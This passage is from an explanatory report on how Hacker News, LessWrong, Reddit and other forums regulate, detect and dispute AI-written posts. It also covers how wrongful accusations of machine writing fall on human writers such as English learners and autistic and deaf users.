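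In practice, the condition about style amounted to a ban. The LessWrong team admitted that it had enforced the policy fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. The March 2026 revision defines "LLM output" (large language model text) by how it was produced, and requires authors to put it in a special block that names the model or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. LessWrong allows light editing by a model, which the Hacker News guideline forbids, and accepts heavier use if the author labels it.

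| How the text came about | Hacker News comments | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model wrote it | Banned | Only with a label |
| A model wrote it and a person edited it | Banned | Only with a label |
| A person wrote it and a model edited it lightly | Banned, though moderators use judgement | Allowed |
| A person wrote it, using facts that a model found | Allowed | Allowed |

The team's reason is that readers want to know what the author thinks. Suppose a reader asks why a post is so confident about some claim, and the author admits that a model wrote the sentence and that it overstates what they believe. The post has then misinformed its readers about the author's views, even if the claim is true. The team thinks heavy AI editing does this too, by adding qualifiers and swapping words in ways that authors overlook. One moderator partly disagreed and was more worried about the implied promise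 that each sentence is interesting enough to be worth reading.

Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's model Gemini along with samples of his past writing, and edits the result. He objected that the new rules, as he read them, would have required him to label several of his most popular posts as machine-written, which he thought readers would take to mean "slop". He suggested that authors could instead declare that they stood by a text as much as if they had written it themselves. A team member replied that they didn't trust people to make this judgement correctly, and had seen even well-regarded members get it wrong. But the team accepted dictation with light editing, and had no objection to the posts Nanda listed.

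Under the new policy, the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its detection software. The rule now applies to established members as well as new ones, and the team was also lowering the threshold. The software can't measure whether an author believes a sentence. Nanda's posts scored zero although a model had helped a good deal with them, while someone whose own prose resembles a chatbot's may get a high score. Authors who are unsure can ask the team to check a text before publishing it.

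The EA Forum chose what its team calls a more liberal option. It requires authors to disclose their use of models and makes low-quality posts less visible, but lets readers decide what to read.

### Content or origin

*Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, a reply in the March thread, argues that it should not matter who or what wrote a comment. It says that dismissing a good comment because a model helped write it commits the genetic fallacy of judging a claim by its source instead of its merits. It points out that people already post with the help of search engines, spell-checkers and friends who proofread, and it sees no obvious point at which such help becomes illegitimate. It adds that many engineers with good ideas write poor English, so a ban on AI editing favours native speakers. The reply also argues that nobody can reliably tell a lightly polished comment from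 a well-written one, and that an unenforceable rule weakens respect for the other rules. It considers shallow comments the forum's real problem, and the rules already discourage those.

The reply has a heading and bullet points that each open with an emphasised phrase, a layout chatbots often use. Its arguments are equally strong whether a model or a person wrote it, and a reader can check each of them.

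Checking posts takes someone's time. A LessWrong moderator reported that the site received about a dozen obviously machine-written posts a day, and that skimming and rejecting them took 5 to 15 minutes in total, or 25 to 75 seconds per post. If it took 20 minutes to read a post closely enough to find out whether its ideas hold up, judging all twelve by their content would take four hours a day.

A long comment used to be evidence that a person thought the subject worth some trouble, because writing it took longer than reading it. A language model can produce one in seconds, so length is no longer evidence of effort. Several people on Hacker News felt that posting a machine-written comment was disrespectful because readers spend more time on it than the poster did.

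A second objection is that machine-written text is hard to respond to usefully. In levkk's thread, a user who had reviewed hundreds of AI-written documents at work found it impossible to give useful feedback on them. When a document contained a mistake, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the author had misunderstood the material or had failed to notice the model's error. When it contained a surprising idea, there might be nobody who could explain where it came from. Someone suggested pasting the document into a model and asking questions there, to get answers in seconds. The reviewer replied that you can almost never learn from a model why the author left out some similar approach.

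Another participant thought that people are responsible for everything they post, whatever tools they use, and that the complaints should be about those who don't take that responsibility. Similarly, *llm acceptable use policy* would let people post machine text once they had improved it enough to be worth reading. This is a reasonable standard for a careful writer, but LessWrong had a similar rule, which required people to spend a minute per 50 words, and it did not work well, partly because moderators can't see how long anyone spent.

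The argument for judging posts by their content gets stronger as models improve. One critic of LessWrong's policy wanted the forum to accept AI-written research on AI safety purely on its quality. The critic complained that under the existing rules, people had to produce good research and then persuade readers that it was worth reading even though an AI had written it. A defender of the policy told the critic to look through the public list of rejected posts and say whether the forum would be better with unmarked machine text. The critic was thinking of the best machine-written posts, while the defender was thinking of typical ones, which are far more numerous. A forum has to write one rule for both before anyone has read them.

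A label partly resolves this, since readers who care only about content can read a labelled passage and others can skip it. But readers don't judge labelled text neutrally, and Nanda thought he might come to skip LessWrong's labelled blocks. That gives authors a reason to leave machine-written text unlabelled, so a labelling rule needs enforcement almost as much as a ban does.

### Reddit's checks on accounts

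According to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), Reddit's policies allow people to write posts and comments with AI, but community moderators can set stricter rules. Reddit itself focuses on whether a person is running the account.

On 25 March 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, published a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". It introduced an "App" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways (PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*, 2026). Reddit was already removing about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, many before any user had seen them, and it promised to make suspected bots easier to report (Business Standard's *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human*).

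The human checks apply only to accounts that seem "fishy", for example because they post too quickly. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that users can pass with a passkey or Apple's Face ID, and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. The company was also considering World ID, which scans people's faces. Huffman wanted to confirm that a person is behind an account without finding out who.

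These checks would probably have stopped thegentlemetre, which answered AskReddit questions faster than anyone could type. They would have been less likely to stop the accounts on r/changemyview, which each posted about three comments a week after random delays. Even if Reddit had become suspicious, the researcher behind each account could have passed a face check. Someone who copies a chatbot's answers into Reddit by hand could pass too. The checks make it harder to run thousands of accounts, but they can't show who wrote a comment.

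In July 2026 Reddit announced that it was also using AI to fight spam (Chen, *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, 2026). One target is stealth marketing aimed at chatbots. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, pay to use Reddit's discussions, and chatbots often cite them, so a company that plants praise for its product on Reddit may get ChatGPT to recommend it (The Star, *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*, 2026).

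Such a comment doesn't need upvotes or human readers, so it lacks much of what used to make spam conspicuous. Moderators of r/biohackers, a community about supplements and do-it-yourself biology, restricted posts about peptides and hormone treatments after finding that companies selling them had been seeding the community with promotional posts, according to Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026). The restrictions also affect people who have real experience with these treatments and want to discuss it.

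### The moderators of AskHistorians

Boran (2026) describes a Cornell University study that interviewed 15 volunteer Reddit moderators, who together looked after more than a hundred communities. They said that AI-generated content lowered the quality of posts and disturbed relations between members, and that they struggled to enforce rules against it at scale.

Sarah Gilbert, who helps moderate the Reddit community AskHistorians, describes the work there in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). People ask questions about history, and every answer must be comprehensive and in depth. The moderators delete jokes, links and short replies, even correct ones, because Reddit's voting favours whatever is posted first and an expert needs time to write a good answer.

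Machine-written answers have the same advantage of speed and are harder to remove. A moderator can reject a one-line joke at a glance, but a chatbot's answer is long, fluent and well organised, as the rules require, so someone who knows the subject has to read it carefully. Gilbert writes that the team used to evaluate writers' expertise and now also has to check whether they are human, which leaves less time for the expert review that readers rely on.

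The team has also banned real people it mistook for bots and wrongly accused people of using AI. People can appeal, and the rules allow some uses of AI, but Gilbert has seen people withdraw from the community after moderators wrongly accused them. Since most answers come from people, even a fairly accurate moderator will make many such mistakes.

Users also accuse each other of posting machine-written comments, and the moderators delete all public accusations. AskHistorians does get AI-powered bots, but Gilbert says users rarely accuse them. The accused are often people with real expertise, including a famous historian with a long record in the community.

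### Who gets accused of writing "AI slop"

In *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, Miklian and Katsos (2026) studied accusations of AI writing in 25 million comments posted on Hacker News and Reddit between 2023 and 2026. They used a language model to judge a sample of 7,500 accusations and classified what people were trying to do in 300 confirmed ones.

The share of accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and 94% of the insulting mentions now contain the word "slop". To check whether users had become more suspicious of everything, the researchers also tracked older words for fake comments, such as "shill" and "astroturf". These did not increase in the same way, so the growth is specific to AI. The tone also changed, from mocking the writer to objecting that AI text doesn't belong on the forum.

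Miklian and Katsos then compared comments that people had accused of being AI-written with similar comments that no one had accused. Some features of prose statistically distinguish AI text from human text, but they did not predict which human comments people accused. If accusers were picking out the human writers who sound most like a machine, these features should have been more common in the accused comments.

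The researchers conclude that the accusations mostly serve to police who belongs in the community, and that better detection software would not end them. The first half of their result is better supported than this explanation, because sincere readers who rely on bad clues would produce the same pattern. Jakesch and colleagues found that readers do use bad clues, such as treating grammar mistakes as a sign of machine writing. Those readers might well stop making accusations if a reliable detector corrected them, but someone who uses "slop" to drive a newcomer away would not. The comparison also depends on knowing which comments were human, which is hard to establish for anything written since 2023.

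Either way, human writers can do little to protect themselves. Someone who writes every word alone, as Hacker News asks, may still be accused, and avoiding the features that distinguish AI text won't help if accusers are reacting to something else. This weakens dang's argument that banning AI editing protects people who are unsure of their English. The ban probably spares them some justified complaints, but not unjustified ones.

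Gilbert reports that people accused of posting machine-written comments are often English learners, especially from former Commonwealth countries, or people with disabilities. In WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, a deaf Reddit user named Campbell says she struggled to communicate as a child until writing became her lifeline. She now discusses consciousness and Jungian psychology on Reddit as a hobby, where people keep telling her that the thoughts in her posts are not her own.

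Detection software has a similar but smaller bias. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a test of a detector on 33,216 Reddit posts, all cut to 300 words so that length could not affect the result. The detector flagged 1.7% of the posts from a group of probably autistic writers and 1.2% of those from Reddit in general. Both rates are low for a single post, but if flags fell at random, someone who wrote 50 long posts would have a 58% chance of at least one flag in the first group and a 45% chance in the second. On a forum that rejects posts automatically, each flag could mean a lost post or an appeal to the moderators.

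Accusations also spoil discussions for the people who make them. In the July thread about AI-generated articles, the user who reviewed documents at work wrote a long, patient answer to somebody who disagreed. After reading that person's earlier comments, the user decided that a model had written the comment they had answered, and called themselves an idiot for replying. The accused person denied it.
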